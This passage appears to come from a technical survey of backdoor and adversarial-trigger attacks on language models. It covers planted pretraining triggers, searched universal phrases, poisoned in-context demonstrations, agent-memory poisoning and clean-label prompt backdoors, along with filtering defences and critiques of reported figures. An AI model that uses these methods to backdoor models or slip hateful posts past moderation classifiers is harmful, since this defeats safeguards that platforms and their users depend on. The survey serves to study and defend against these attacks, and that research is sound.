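$$\mathcal{L}_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in D'}\big\lVert F_B(x',t_i)-v_i\big\rVert_2$$

$D'$ is a collection of ordinary sentences $x'$, each with one word $y$ hidden, and $F_B(x',t_i)$ is the embedding at the blank when the sentence also contains the trigger $t_i$. The loss reaches zero when each trigger produces its own target embedding, regardless of the other words in the sentence. The attacker adds this loss to the usual pretraining loss so that the model still fills blanks normally when no trigger is present.

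The link between the trigger and the target embedding survives because fine-tuning on a few dozen examples changes the model very little. None of those examples contains the trigger, so none of them trains the model to break the link. The developer teaches the classifier which embeddings go with which label, and the target embedding falls under one of them. The trigger then produces that label, which the attacker didn't need to know in advance.

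The attacker can't predict which label that will be, so Xu and colleagues planted six triggers. They chose the targets so that any two were either at right angles or opposites. If a flat boundary through the origin separated two labels, opposite targets would lie on different sides, so each opposite pair would supply one trigger for each label. Real boundaries need not be flat, but on average 99.5% of correct answers changed under at least one of the six triggers, and the lowest figure for any task was 98.1%.

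The tampering was hard to detect from accuracy on clean inputs. On fake reviews, classifiers built on the tampered model scored 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for those built on the original. Training on up to 128 examples per class did not remove the backdoor.

### Searching an unaltered model

The other attacker tampers with nothing. They download the public model and search for a phrase $t$ that makes it as bad as possible at predicting hidden words:

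$$\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in D'}\log F_O(x',t)_y$$

$F_O(x',t)_y$ is the probability that the original model gives to the correct word $y$ when the phrase is in the sentence. The search follows the model's gradients, much like the 2019 method of Wallace and colleagues, but its objective needs only plain text instead of the victim's task and a target label. Xu and colleagues hid words near the start or end of each passage and put the phrase close to the blank, because most prompt templates have that layout.

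They expected such phrases to survive fine-tuning because the phrases disrupt the prediction of a word at a blank, and the finished classifier still makes that prediction with largely the same weights. Plots of the embeddings support this. Adding a found phrase usually shifted the embedding at the blank clearly, though less than a planted trigger did. Training on more examples per class weakened the found phrases, as one would expect if their effect depends on the classifier staying close to the original model.

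The search objective only approximates the attacker's goal of changing the predicted label. Suppose a classifier gives "hate" a probability of 0.6 and "harmless" 0.1. A phrase that lowers these to 0.06 and 0.01 leaves "hate" as the prediction, while one that lowers only "hate" to 0.06 flips the label. If "hate" was the hidden word, the search scores both phrases equally. A planted trigger doesn't allow this variation because it fixes the whole embedding, which may be one reason why found phrases did less well.

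### Measured effects

The table gives the share of correct answers that changed. The found and random phrases are each five tokens (words or word fragments) long, and the ± figures show the spread across four prompt templates.

| Task | Random words | Found phrases | Found phrases, moved to BERT-large | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7% | 36.0% ± 21.2 | 38.3% | 99.7% |
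| Fake news | 12.8% | 61.8% ± 23.9 | 47.7% | 99.8% |
| Hate speech | 29.2% | 51.1% ± 17.4 | 47.6% | 99.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1% | 43.7% ± 7.4 | 18.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.0% | 62.6% ± 21.6 | 49.4% | 99.9% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 43.9% ± 38.3 | 45.9% | 100% |
| Average | 17.7% | 49.9% | 41.3% | 99.5% |

Random words account for about 18 of the 50 percentage points that the found phrases average, and the search adds the other 32. The search contributes most on fake news (49 points) and least on fake reviews (18 points).

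The wording of the prompt strongly affects how well the classifier resists triggers. On news topics, the spread across templates is almost as large as the average, so some templates must have protected the classifier far better than others. Two of the four templates for each task had only a blank next to the text. The other two had a few hand-written words around the blank and were more robust. A developer could therefore gain some protection by testing several templates, although an attacker might then search for phrases that work against the chosen one.

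To use the best set of found phrases, an attacker must also know whether the blank comes before or after the text, because Xu and colleagues searched separately for each layout. This knowledge made little difference at five words, where a set of all-purpose phrases averaged 48.4%. The gap was wider at three words, with 36.0% for the layout-specific phrases and 29.3% for the all-purpose ones.

An item counts as flipped if any of three phrases works, so the average success rate of a single phrase could be between 17% and 50%.

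In one published example, the same phrase changed the classifier's label for a fake news item to "real" and for a hateful tweet to "harmless". But the averages pool all classes, so they do not show how often the phrases let hateful posts through and how often they make the classifier flag innocent ones, which a moderator would also want to know.

### Transfer to other models and training methods

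Phrases found on RoBERTa-large flipped 41.3% of correct answers in classifiers built on BERT-large, an older masked language model with a similar design. The attacker may therefore not need to know which public model the developer chose. Overall success was lower than on RoBERTa-large, falling by more than half on IMDB reviews but rising slightly on news topics. Xu and colleagues give no random-word figure for BERT-large, so it is unclear how much of the 41.3% comes from the search. If random words did as much damage there as on RoBERTa-large, the search would account for about 24 points.

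Classifiers made by ordinary fine-tuning looked much safer. They have no blank to attack, because a new output layer computes the label from the embedding of a special marker added to the text. Xu and colleagues searched for phrases that moved this embedding as far as possible in the public model. In the fine-tuned classifiers, five-word phrases found this way flipped 9.3% of correct answers on average, compared with 7.0% for random words. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the marker's embedding drastically, so a phrase chosen using the old embedding loses its effect.

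The comparison changes several things at once, including the training method, the part of the model under attack and the search objective. A better search objective might find more damaging triggers. Random words require no search objective, and they also flipped far fewer answers than under prompt-based fine-tuning (7.0% against 17.7%). At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from the prompt-based classifiers' general sensitivity to irrelevant text.

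### Filtering out unlikely words

Because triggers rarely fit the sentence around them, Xu and colleagues defended against them with a simplified version of ONION, an existing method. Their filter uses a second language model, GPT-2 large, to compute the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it. The filter removes each word whose deletion lowers the perplexity, and the classifier then labels the remaining text.

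The filter cut the success rate of attacks using five-word found phrases from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech and from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST film reviews. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. The filter was much less effective against planted triggers, whose success rate fell only from 99.6% to 87.9% on hate speech and from 99.9% to 79.7% on SST.

The weak result for planted triggers is surprising, since each is a single rare string that should stand out. The counting method may partly explain it. If three of the six triggers lead to the wrong label for a given post, the filter has to remove all three to stop the attack. A filter that removed each one independently half of the time would stop only one attack in eight, which is close to the result on hate speech.

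An attacker can also make the phrase itself less surprising. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, added a second term to the search objective, which rewards phrases whose words are likely to follow one another:

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{adv}(t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{sem}(t)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as the model gets worse at predicting the hidden word, and $\mathcal{L}_{sem}$ falls as the phrase becomes more natural. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and setting it to zero gives the earlier attack. With the best of several values of $\alpha$, attack success was above 70% on all of the same six datasets and close to 100% on three of them. An attacker who had to choose $\alpha$ in advance would probably do worse. ChatGPT judged texts with the new phrases more natural than texts with the old ones in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the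 phrase length. Human evaluators still found the new phrases unnatural.

Xu and Wang then tried a similar filter, which deletes a word only if doing so changes the perplexity by more than a set threshold. It blocked fewer attacks than the first filter and lowered clean accuracy more. The earlier five-word phrases still flipped 41.6% of correct answers on SST and 45.6% on hate speech, while clean accuracy fell by about 10 and 16 points, respectively. The more natural phrases flipped 54.8% and 48.3% on average. Some became more effective after filtering, perhaps because the filter also deleted words that the classifier needed.

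The two versions of the filter differ in detail, so it remains uncertain how much filtering protects the classifier. Neither result justifies relying on word filtering alone, especially for hate speech, where slang, misspellings and unusual words may carry the meaning the classifier has to detect.

### Why the same phrase works on many inputs

Many of the phrases that Xu and colleagues found look like leftovers from web pages, such as button labels, menu items and scraps of page code. Pretraining text includes web pages, and imperfect cleaning leaves these fragments next to the articles. The model may then learn misleading associations between the fragments and the words around them. For example, the fragments may often mark where one text ends and another begins, so the model may learn to rely less on the words before them when it fills a blank.

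Wallace and colleagues gave a different explanation for their strongest triggers, which exploited words that occurred mostly with one label in the victim's dataset. The search here used no labelled dataset, so the association must come from pretraining or from how the model processes text in general.

The web-page explanation is based mostly on how the phrases look. A proper test would clean the pretraining text, train the model again and repeat the search. The explanation also fits poorly with the results on BERT, because the phrases seemed to transfer to it even though it was pretrained on books and Wikipedia articles, which should contain little text from buttons and menus. In addition, the phrases that Xu and Wang found include names from video games and spaceflight alongside the web-page fragments. Leftover web-page text may therefore be one of several sources of disruptive words.

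Work on chat models points to a more general mechanism. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined suffixes that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Just before the model starts its reply, these suffixes dominate its attention to an unusual degree, and the user's request has less influence. The effect is stronger for more universal suffixes. Because softmax attention weights add up to 1, any weight the suffix gains comes from the rest of the text. A string that dominates attention in this way should work on many inputs, since the model's output depends less on the content of each one.

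The study also included interventions on the mechanism, which provide stronger evidence than a correlation. Encouraging the effect made suffixes more universal, and suppressing it weakened the jailbreaks with little harm to the model's usefulness. However, the study used a different kind of model and a different attack goal, and it is unknown whether phrases made of web-page fragments capture a masked language model's attention in the same way.

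### Fake-news and hate-speech classifiers today

The 2022 result applies most directly to developers who download a public model and fine-tune it with a prompt and a few examples. They can reduce the risk from found phrases by using more training data and a hand-written template. Neither measure has been shown to stop planted triggers, so the origin of the model matters more against those. Articles innocently copied from a news site may also contain web-page fragments, which could cause errors without any attacker. Deleting such text or treating it as suspicious would affect honest users.

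Many classifiers today are instead instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow written requests and can label a post without further training. Xu and Wang ran an early test of such a model on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model that they could access only through its interface. Phrases found using RoBERTa-large flipped 64.2% of GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers on fake news and 39.9% on hate speech. The fake-news figure means little, because the model's clean accuracy was only 54.9% with two possible labels. If a model is close to guessing, any disturbance could turn about half of its correct answers into wrong ones. Clean accuracy on hate speech was 68.6%, so that result is somewhat more informative, but there is no random-word comparison for either task.

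In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) attacked a sentiment classifier using the 2019 code of Wallace and colleagues. They do not name the classifier's architecture, so despite the paper's recent date, its results are not evidence about instruction-tuned models. Adding one ordinary negative word three times cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. Sentiment is a difficult test case, however, because the added word expresses an opinion, which makes it debatable whether the classifier's new answer is wrong. Retraining over 100 rounds of fresh attacks raised accuracy under attack from 3% to 49%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews.

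Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, provide the closest modern counterpart to the search on an unaltered model. For each of four open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they looked for a phrase that makes the model less likely to begin its answer with the word (or word fragment) it would normally use first. Like the 2022 search, this one used only general text, with no labels and no knowledge of the later tasks. The attacker does need to see the model's probabilities. Adding one fixed phrase per model to the end of every request lowered scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following by an average of 40.2 percentage points.

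A trigger made with the 2019 method had almost no effect on the same models. Hand-written distracting instructions lowered scores by 12.1 points, even though Wu and colleagues chose the most damaging ones separately for each model and benchmark. Instruction tuning thus seems to have made the older trigger method ineffective without removing the underlying weakness. Losses also varied widely around the average, from 20.5 points on Llama 3.1 to 66.5 on Qwen2.5. They depended heavily on which auxiliary model proposed candidate phrases. On Gemma 2, the loss ranged from 1.1 to 47.7 points, so a developer whose own search finds no effective trigger can't conclude that the model is safe.

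For moderation, the kind of failure matters as much as its frequency. Human reviewers examined 250 failures for each model. In 88% of Qwen2.5's failures, the answer collapsed into very short output, and 97% of Mistral's were long digressions. A moderation system could detect many such outputs and send the post to a person. But 61% of Llama 3.1's failures were wrong answers in the correct form, which a system would accept as normal. None of the nine benchmarks involved hate speech or fake news, and Wu and colleagues tested no defence.

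In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classification model from TypeSafe. Jev receives the developer's question and the text to judge in separate fields, and returns a probability for each possible answer. The attacker could change only the text and see only the probabilities. For each of nine document datasets, a search on ten documents produced one short suffix. These suffixes changed Jev's answer on 114 of the 264 unseen documents (43%) that it had classified correctly and confidently, while a neutral note changed none. The rate varied from 10% on news texts to 67% on patents.

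The suffixes could not contain words related to the question's subject, so they did not change the correct answer. Liu and colleagues left sentiment out of their totals because a suffix that follows this rule could still change the sentiment of a review. All the flips turned a correct "yes" into "no". In a hate speech filter, this error would let hateful posts through, but the datasets covered subjects such as sport, patents and court decisions instead.

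When Liu and colleagues moved a suffix built for one dataset to another dataset with a different question, it flipped the classification of 18% of documents on average. The strongest suffix flipped 90% to 100% of documents on five other datasets. An attacker could therefore develop a suffix on their own account using a harmless question, then try it on another customer's moderation system. Telling Jev to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it did not weaken the most common form of suffix, which contained no instructions.

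## Altered demonstrations that mislead language models

An attacker who can't get a strange phrase past a platform's filter may still manipulate the model by altering the examples in its prompt. Three groups tested this by changing the wording of the demonstrations while leaving the query and labels unchanged. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made small edits, such as swapping letters, to lower the probability of the right answer. Zhou and colleagues appended short suffixes to push the model towards a chosen answer. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to disturb the model's internal state as much as possible, without targeting a particular answer. The models learned each task from the prompt alone, so the results measure in-context learning directly, unlike those for the fine-tuned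 classifiers in the previous section.

### AdvICL: small edits that lower the right answer's probability

In Wang and colleagues' AdvICL method, the attacker can send prompts and see the probabilities of the next word, but not the model's weights. A search ranks the words in the demonstrations by importance. For each word, it tries inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing the whole word, and keeps the change that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It stops when the model's predicted label changes or the attempts run out.

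Each edited demonstration must stay close to the original, with a similarity of at least 0.8 as measured by a separate sentence encoder. Earlier attacks applied a single limit to the whole text. In a long prompt, that would let the attacker heavily distort one example, because the rest of the prompt keeps the overall similarity high. Annotators who checked successful attacks found 88% to 96% of the edited prompts coherent, grammatical and fluent, depending on the task and the number of demonstrations.

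The basic attack requires knowing the query in advance, which few real attackers would, so Wang and colleagues built a reusable version. It runs the search on 15 sample queries in turn, for three rounds, and accepts new edits only if they lower accuracy on the whole sample. Like a universal trigger, this version is meant to work on many queries, but its edits are spread over text that was already in the prompt.

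The table gives the share of clean accuracy that the edits removed on LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta.

| Task | Known query, 1 demonstration | Known query, 8 demonstrations | Unseen queries, 1 demonstration | Unseen queries, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 59% | 98% | 73% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 42% | 56% | 15% | 41% |
| TREC (question types) | 42% | 91% | 22% | 50% |
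| RTE (entailment) | 78% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

The RTE results show how much the known-query figures depend on repeated tries. With eight demonstrations, the model's clean accuracy on this two-label task was only 61.8%, so many of its correct answers were probably right by a narrow margin. A search that keeps editing until the answer flips will eventually change nearly all of them. The reusable edits are not revised for each new query, and they lowered average accuracy on RTE only from 63.9% to 57.7%. On SST-2, they cut accuracy from 93.7% to 55.3%, which is little better than guessing.

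Edits from the basic attack mostly failed on other queries. On RTE and TREC, they removed less than 9% of clean accuracy, and in a few settings accuracy rose slightly. Most of the transfer therefore comes from searching over several queries at once. On DBpedia with one demonstration, the reusable edits worked better than the tailored ones, perhaps because their search ran many more times.

### Suffixes that force a chosen answer

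Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a model with a ready-made prompt and can compute gradients. The attacker searches for a few words to add to the end of each demonstration's text, just before its label. Like the search of Wallace and colleagues, the method uses gradients to find words that lower the loss for the attacker's chosen answer, such as "positive". It searches over the suffixes of all the demonstrations together and tests a random batch of the suggested words at each step. Two training queries were enough for the sentiment task. The attack adds no suffix to the query, unlike the backdoor attacks in the next section.

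Zhou and colleagues tested four models with 6.7 to 13 billion weights on two sets of film reviews. With eight clean demonstrations, the models labelled 81% to 93% of negative reviews correctly. With eight altered ones, they called nearly every review positive and labelled only 0% to 0.8% of negative reviews correctly. Suffixes learned on one set of reviews also worked with demonstrations and queries from the other.

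Two altered demonstrations were much less reliable. Under the gradient method, LLaMA3.1-8b, the newest of the four models, still recognised 73.4% of the negative reviews in SST-2, down from 86.0%. A simpler greedy search, which used the same loss but no gradients, reduced accuracy to 53.0%. With eight demonstrations, the gradient method reduced LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy to zero, while the greedy search left it at 84.8%. The greedy search still worked almost perfectly on the two older models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-13b. Access to the weights may therefore matter more on some models than on others.

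Character edits modelled on AdvICL barely changed how often LLaMA3.1-8b recognised negative reviews. However, they are a poor baseline for this attack because they are not designed to push the model towards "positive" specifically.

Zhou and colleagues call the suffixes stealthy because they raise the prompt's average perplexity very little, but an average can hide a few words that stand out individually. In their defence experiments, the ONION word filter, described in the previous section, recovered none of the lost accuracy on LLaMA3.1-8b but more than 70% of it on Vicuna-7b, a chat model derived from LLaMA.

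### ICLPoison: disturbing the model's hidden states

He et al. study an attacker who can edit some or all of a dataset from which someone else will draw demonstrations at random. The attacker doesn't know the queries, the prompt template, the number of demonstrations or the victim's model, so they prepare the edits on an open model of their own.

With no query and no target answer, the attacker needs something else to optimise. ICLPoison uses the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. Earlier research had found that these states carry a compact representation of the task the demonstrations describe. To test whether disturbing them does harm, He and colleagues added random noise to them in Llama2-7B. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the noise went into every layer instead of only the most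 informative one. The attack therefore looks for the edit $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{l}\;\left\lVert \frac{h_l(x)}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}-\frac{h_l(\delta(x))}{\lVert h_l(\delta(x))\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the text of one demonstration, $\delta(x)$ is its edited version, and $h_l$ is the hidden state in layer $l$ when a stand-in query follows the demonstration. Dividing by the length of each list puts all layers on the same scale. Because the formula takes the minimum, the least affected layer sets the score. An edit that shifts three layers by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.1, which is lower than the score of an edit that shifts each of them by 0.4.

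He and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms, replacing characters, and adding a suffix, limiting each kind of edit to five changes per demonstration. When they altered the whole dataset and used five demonstrations per prompt, Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 88.6% to between 18.5% and 26.8%.

Those figures are suspiciously low. SST-2 has two labels, so a model that had learned nothing from the prompt would score about 50%, and nothing in the objective favours the opposite label. He and colleagues do not explain the low scores. The models may have stopped answering with a label, which would count as an error if they were free to generate any text. A system that only compares the probabilities of the permitted labels, like the one Wang and colleagues used, might then lose much less accuracy.

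For GPT-4, whose weights are not public, they used edits prepared on Llama2-7B. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| Emo (emotions in tweets) | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
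| Poem (sentiment of verses) | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| AG (news topics) | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

The paper's headline claim of a 10% decrease on GPT-4 is correct if it means percentage points. The 15 drops range from 4.0 to 16.2 points and average 10.3. Random labels, a crude baseline, lowered performance by 4.2 points on average, about 6 points less than the optimised edits. The paper also describes GPT-4 as particularly sensitive to character replacement, but that had the smallest average effect of the three kinds of edit (8.9 points).

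Random labels hurt the smaller models more than the paper's text suggests. The paper reports a performance drop of less than 7%, which is true of Llama2-7B on SST-2, but on Emo the same model fell from 73.1% to 43.6%. Models of this size evidently use some information from the labels, at least on tasks with more than two classes.

In the GPT-4 experiment, the attacker had altered every available example. He and colleagues tested smaller shares only on Llama2-7B with SST-2, where altering 10% of the dataset lowered accuracy by just over 7 points and altering 20% lowered it by 15. When a prompt uses five randomly drawn examples, the chance that at least one is altered is 41% at the 10% share and 67% at the 20% share. Prompts with no altered examples are unaffected, so the others must have lost roughly 17 and 22 points on average. A single altered example in five therefore does moderate damage,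 far less than the 70-point loss when synonym edits reached all five.

Rewriting the demonstrations with GPT-4 before use removed most of the effect of suffixes, raising accuracy on SST-2 from 20.4% to 80.2%. It helped less against synonyms, raising accuracy from 18.5% to 52.1%, because a faithful paraphrase tends to keep words that fit the sentence. On unaltered examples, rewriting lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

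None of the three groups tested random edits of the same size and kind in its main experiments, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the search.

### What happens inside the model

All three attacks leave the query and labels intact, so the change in wording must alter how the model uses them. Zhou and colleagues propose that the suffixes draw attention away from the query. Their evidence is a map of the attention weights in LLaMA-7b for one review, in which two suffix words receive the largest weights. A large weight shows that the model collects information from a word, but that information may contribute little to the answer. A proper test would block attention to the suffixes and check whether the model then answers correctly. The study of jailbreak suffixes in the previous section intervened on attention in this way, but for a different kind of attack.

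Zhou and colleagues also use attention to explain why clean demonstrations worked better as a defence when they came first. Their attention maps show the model attending mainly to the front of the prompt. But in their jailbreak experiments, clean demonstrations worked far better at the end. With four altered demonstrations, the attack on Vicuna-7b succeeded 97.2% of the time. Adding clean demonstrations at the front lowered this to 86.0%, while adding them at the end lowered it to 4.3%. A general bias toward the front of the prompt can't explain both results.

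The ICLPoison experiments offer somewhat better evidence for a shared mechanism. Noise in the hidden states directly lowers accuracy, and so do edits that the attacker selected only to move those states. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports a similar movement for harmful requests, with each additional adversarial demonstration shifting the model's representation of the same request further. Still, almost any successful attack must change the hidden states somewhere, since the answer comes from them, and it remains unclear which change matters.

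*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested this causally for a simpler manipulation, in which all eight demonstrations have the same label, and that label is wrong for the query. If the query describes a dog, for example, every demonstration is labeled "cat". Accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. Liu then ran Pythia-1B on the misleading prompt but replaced the output of three attention layers with their output on a prompt with correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 that the correct prompt produced.

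Liu examined which answer each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favoured. Even with misleading labels, the middle layers almost always favoured the right answer, but the last few layers overrode it. The model had therefore processed the query correctly before the demonstrations changed its answer. If suffixes work the same way, "distraction from the query" describes them poorly. However, Liu changed labels rather than wording, and both of these models were close to guessing even with balanced labels. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on the three attacks' text edits.

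### Why more demonstrations can hurt or help

Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model less robust. Zhou and colleagues observe the same for their attack, yet they defend against it by adding demonstrations. The effect depends on whether the attacker or the defender wrote the extra demonstrations.

In AdvICL, the attacker can edit every demonstration. With eight demonstrations instead of one, the attacker can search for edits across about eight times as much text, while the altered share can still be as high as 100%. Zhou's attack also alters every demonstration, by adding a suffix to each. Zhou's defence mixes in clean demonstrations. For example, adding two clean demonstrations to a prompt with four altered ones reduces the altered share from 100% to 67%. As with the linear models discussed earlier, both the number and the proportion of altered examples matter.

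Liu's experiments directly vary the share of demonstrations that carry the misleading label. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 0% when all eight demonstrations carried it, 42% when just one did not, and 86% when the labels were balanced.

The share can't fully explain the effect, because the position of the clean examples also matters. The table shows the percentage of negative SST-2 reviews that each model labelled correctly. Every column except the first used four altered demonstrations.

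| Model | Four clean demonstrations | Attack, no defence | Clean examples added first | Clean examples added last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 |
| Vicuna-7b | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA-13b | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 |

On Vicuna-7b and LLaMA-13b, the same mixture of examples restored most of the accuracy in one order and none of it in the other. Adding examples also changes the prompt layout that the attacker optimised the suffixes for, and there was no comparison with neutral filler text. The attacker also had no chance to search for new suffixes with the defence in place.

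A simpler defence is to use only trusted examples and discard the rest. Given only two clean demonstrations, the four models labelled 76% to 88% of negative reviews correctly, better than with any of the defended prompts. Mixing trusted examples with altered ones makes sense only when the defender can't remove the altered ones, for instance because the publisher has hidden them in the system's prompt. But a user in that position can usually add text only after the altered examples, and that order failed on two of the four models.

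Adding demonstrations does not always strengthen an attack, even when the attacker controls all of them. Zhou's suffixes were meant to make LLaMA-7b label every news article "tech". With four demonstrations, the model still recognised 20% of sports articles and no world news, but with eight it recognised 56% of sports articles and 30% of world news. The reusable AdvICL edits also became less effective on RTE. In these experiments, attacks often grow stronger with more demonstrations, but this depends on the task and on whether the attacker knows the query.

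### Examples from a searchable store

He and colleagues assume that the examples in a prompt are drawn at random, which limits an attacker who controls only a small part of the dataset. If 20 of 10,000 examples come from the attacker, a prompt with five random examples has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Choosing examples by similarity to the query can make the attacker's share of the prompt much larger than their share of the dataset. If a retriever picks the five most similar examples, and the attacker has written all 20 about one brand of phone, a query about that phone could receive only altered examples.

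Yu, He and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval-based in-context learning under attack in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*. According to the summary in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), retrieving demonstrations made models more robust when the attacker changed the query, but could make them more vulnerable when the attacker changed the demonstrations. Both effects make sense if models rely more on examples that resemble the query. Unaltered examples close to the query can then help the model correct for changes to it, while altered ones would mislead the model more than random examples would.

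Retrieval also tends to return examples of the same class, since similar texts often share a label. This makes the labels in the prompt more uniform even without an attacker, and uniform labels caused the collapse in Liu's experiments. Requiring the retriever to return examples of several classes might reduce that risk, though an attacker who can write entries for each class could satisfy the requirement.

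As a defence, Yu and colleagues add attacked versions of examples to the store, so that the model sees distorted text in its demonstrations. This resembles adversarial training but doesn't change the model's weights. They report that it reduced attack success by 15% compared with the baselines. The method assumes that the defender can generate attacks similar to future ones, and many attacks could still succeed after a reduction of that size.

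### Newer models and agents with memory

The direct evidence for AdvICL, the hijacking suffixes and ICLPoison comes from older models, the newest of which are GPT-4 and LLaMA3.1-8b. There appears to be no published replication on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Liu's 2026 experiments include small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but these had no instruction tuning, and Liu manipulated labels. Liu also found that the usual chat format reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to a gap of 18 percentage points. The format's influence varied between model families, so results from plain text prompts may not carry over to chat systems.

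Recent work has moved on to agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools and often save notes for later. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes the closest parallel to poisoned demonstrations. The attacker plants records of supposedly successful past tasks in an agent's memory, each containing an unsafe habit such as skipping a check. The records resemble ordinary work, so the agent retrieves them for similar tasks and may copy the habit. *MemoryDojo* (2026) considers an attacker who does not need to write to the memory directly. The attacker adds text to a single result from an outside tool, and the agent's memory system may save it and bring it back in later sessions.

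*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested poisoned memories on agents that use current models. When an agent retrieved a poisoned memory during a task related to the attacker's goal, the memory influenced its behaviour in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest rate, and 89% with Gemini 3.1, the highest. Measured from the attempt to save the memory through to its effect on the agent's actions, attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones. The results show that newer models often act on retrieved text that an attacker wrote, especially when it looks relevant to the task. Because these memories state preferences or facts instead of pairing inputs with labels, the study is not evidence that a current model would learn a wrong classification rule from altered examples.

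## Correctly labelled demonstrations that carry a hidden trigger

The altered demonstrations in the previous section lower accuracy on ordinary queries, so a developer who tests the prompt on a few known reviews has a good chance of noticing them. An attacker can avoid this by making the demonstrations teach a rule that applies only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. This creates a backdoor in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

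Early versions of this attack changed the demonstrations' labels. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that added a trigger to 8 of 16 demonstrations and gave all eight the attacker's label. A reader could spot the tampering by noticing a positive review labelled "negative". *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presented ICLAttack, a clean-label attack in which every demonstration keeps its correct label.

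### How correct labels can teach a wrong rule

Suppose a prompt contains twelve film reviews, six positive and six negative, and four of the negative ones end with the same harmless sentence, written here as [PATTERN]:

> Review: The jokes fall flat. [PATTERN] Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: The plot drags. [PATTERN] Sentiment: negative

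Two rules fit all twelve reviews. The first is to label each review by the opinion in its text. The second is the same, except that any review containing [PATTERN] is labelled "negative". The rules give different labels only for a favourable review that contains [PATTERN]. The prompt includes no such review, and the attacker then submits one as the query.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose in *ICLShield* that the model learns the opinion rule and the pattern rule at the same time. They derive an upper limit of $1/(R+1)$ on the attack's chance of success, where $R$ is the probability of the opinion rule divided by that of the pattern rule, given the demonstrations. Each demonstration multiplies $R$ by the probability of its label under the opinion rule divided by the probability of its label under the pattern rule.

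In an invented example, $R$ starts at 10. Reviews without [PATTERN] fit both rules equally well and leave $R$ unchanged. On a negative review with [PATTERN], the pattern rule predicts "negative" with certainty, while the opinion rule gives it a probability of 0.7 because the wording leaves some doubt. Four such reviews reduce $R$ to 2.4, which raises the limit to 29%. Six raise it to 46% and twelve to 88%. Mislabelled reviews would be much stronger evidence. If the opinion rule gives a glowing review with [PATTERN] only a 0.1 chance of being "negative", two such reviews labelled "negative" raise the limit to 91%.

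This explanation depends on the doubt. If each rule predicted its intended answer with certainty, as Ren and colleagues assume for simplicity, correctly labelled demonstrations would favour neither rule. A preference for simple cues could also help the attacker. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that language models tend to use such shortcuts in prompts, and that larger models do so more.

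Another possibility is that the model mostly copies the word that followed the same run of text earlier in the prompt, which is cruder than weighing two rules. This would explain why the trigger's position mattered. On five OPT models (open-weight language models from Meta), the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average when the trigger came at the end of each text, directly before the label, but only 19% of the time with the trigger at the start and 18% with it at random positions. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

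Checking labels can't reveal the attack, because every review is labelled correctly. A reviewer has to compare the demonstrations and look for wording that occurs in only one class. In a short prompt, this also happens by chance. A word that appears in four of the twelve reviews has about a 6% chance of falling entirely within one class, and a prompt contains many words. A whole sentence repeated in four unrelated reviews is more suspicious than a single shared word.

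### A trigger in the text or in the template

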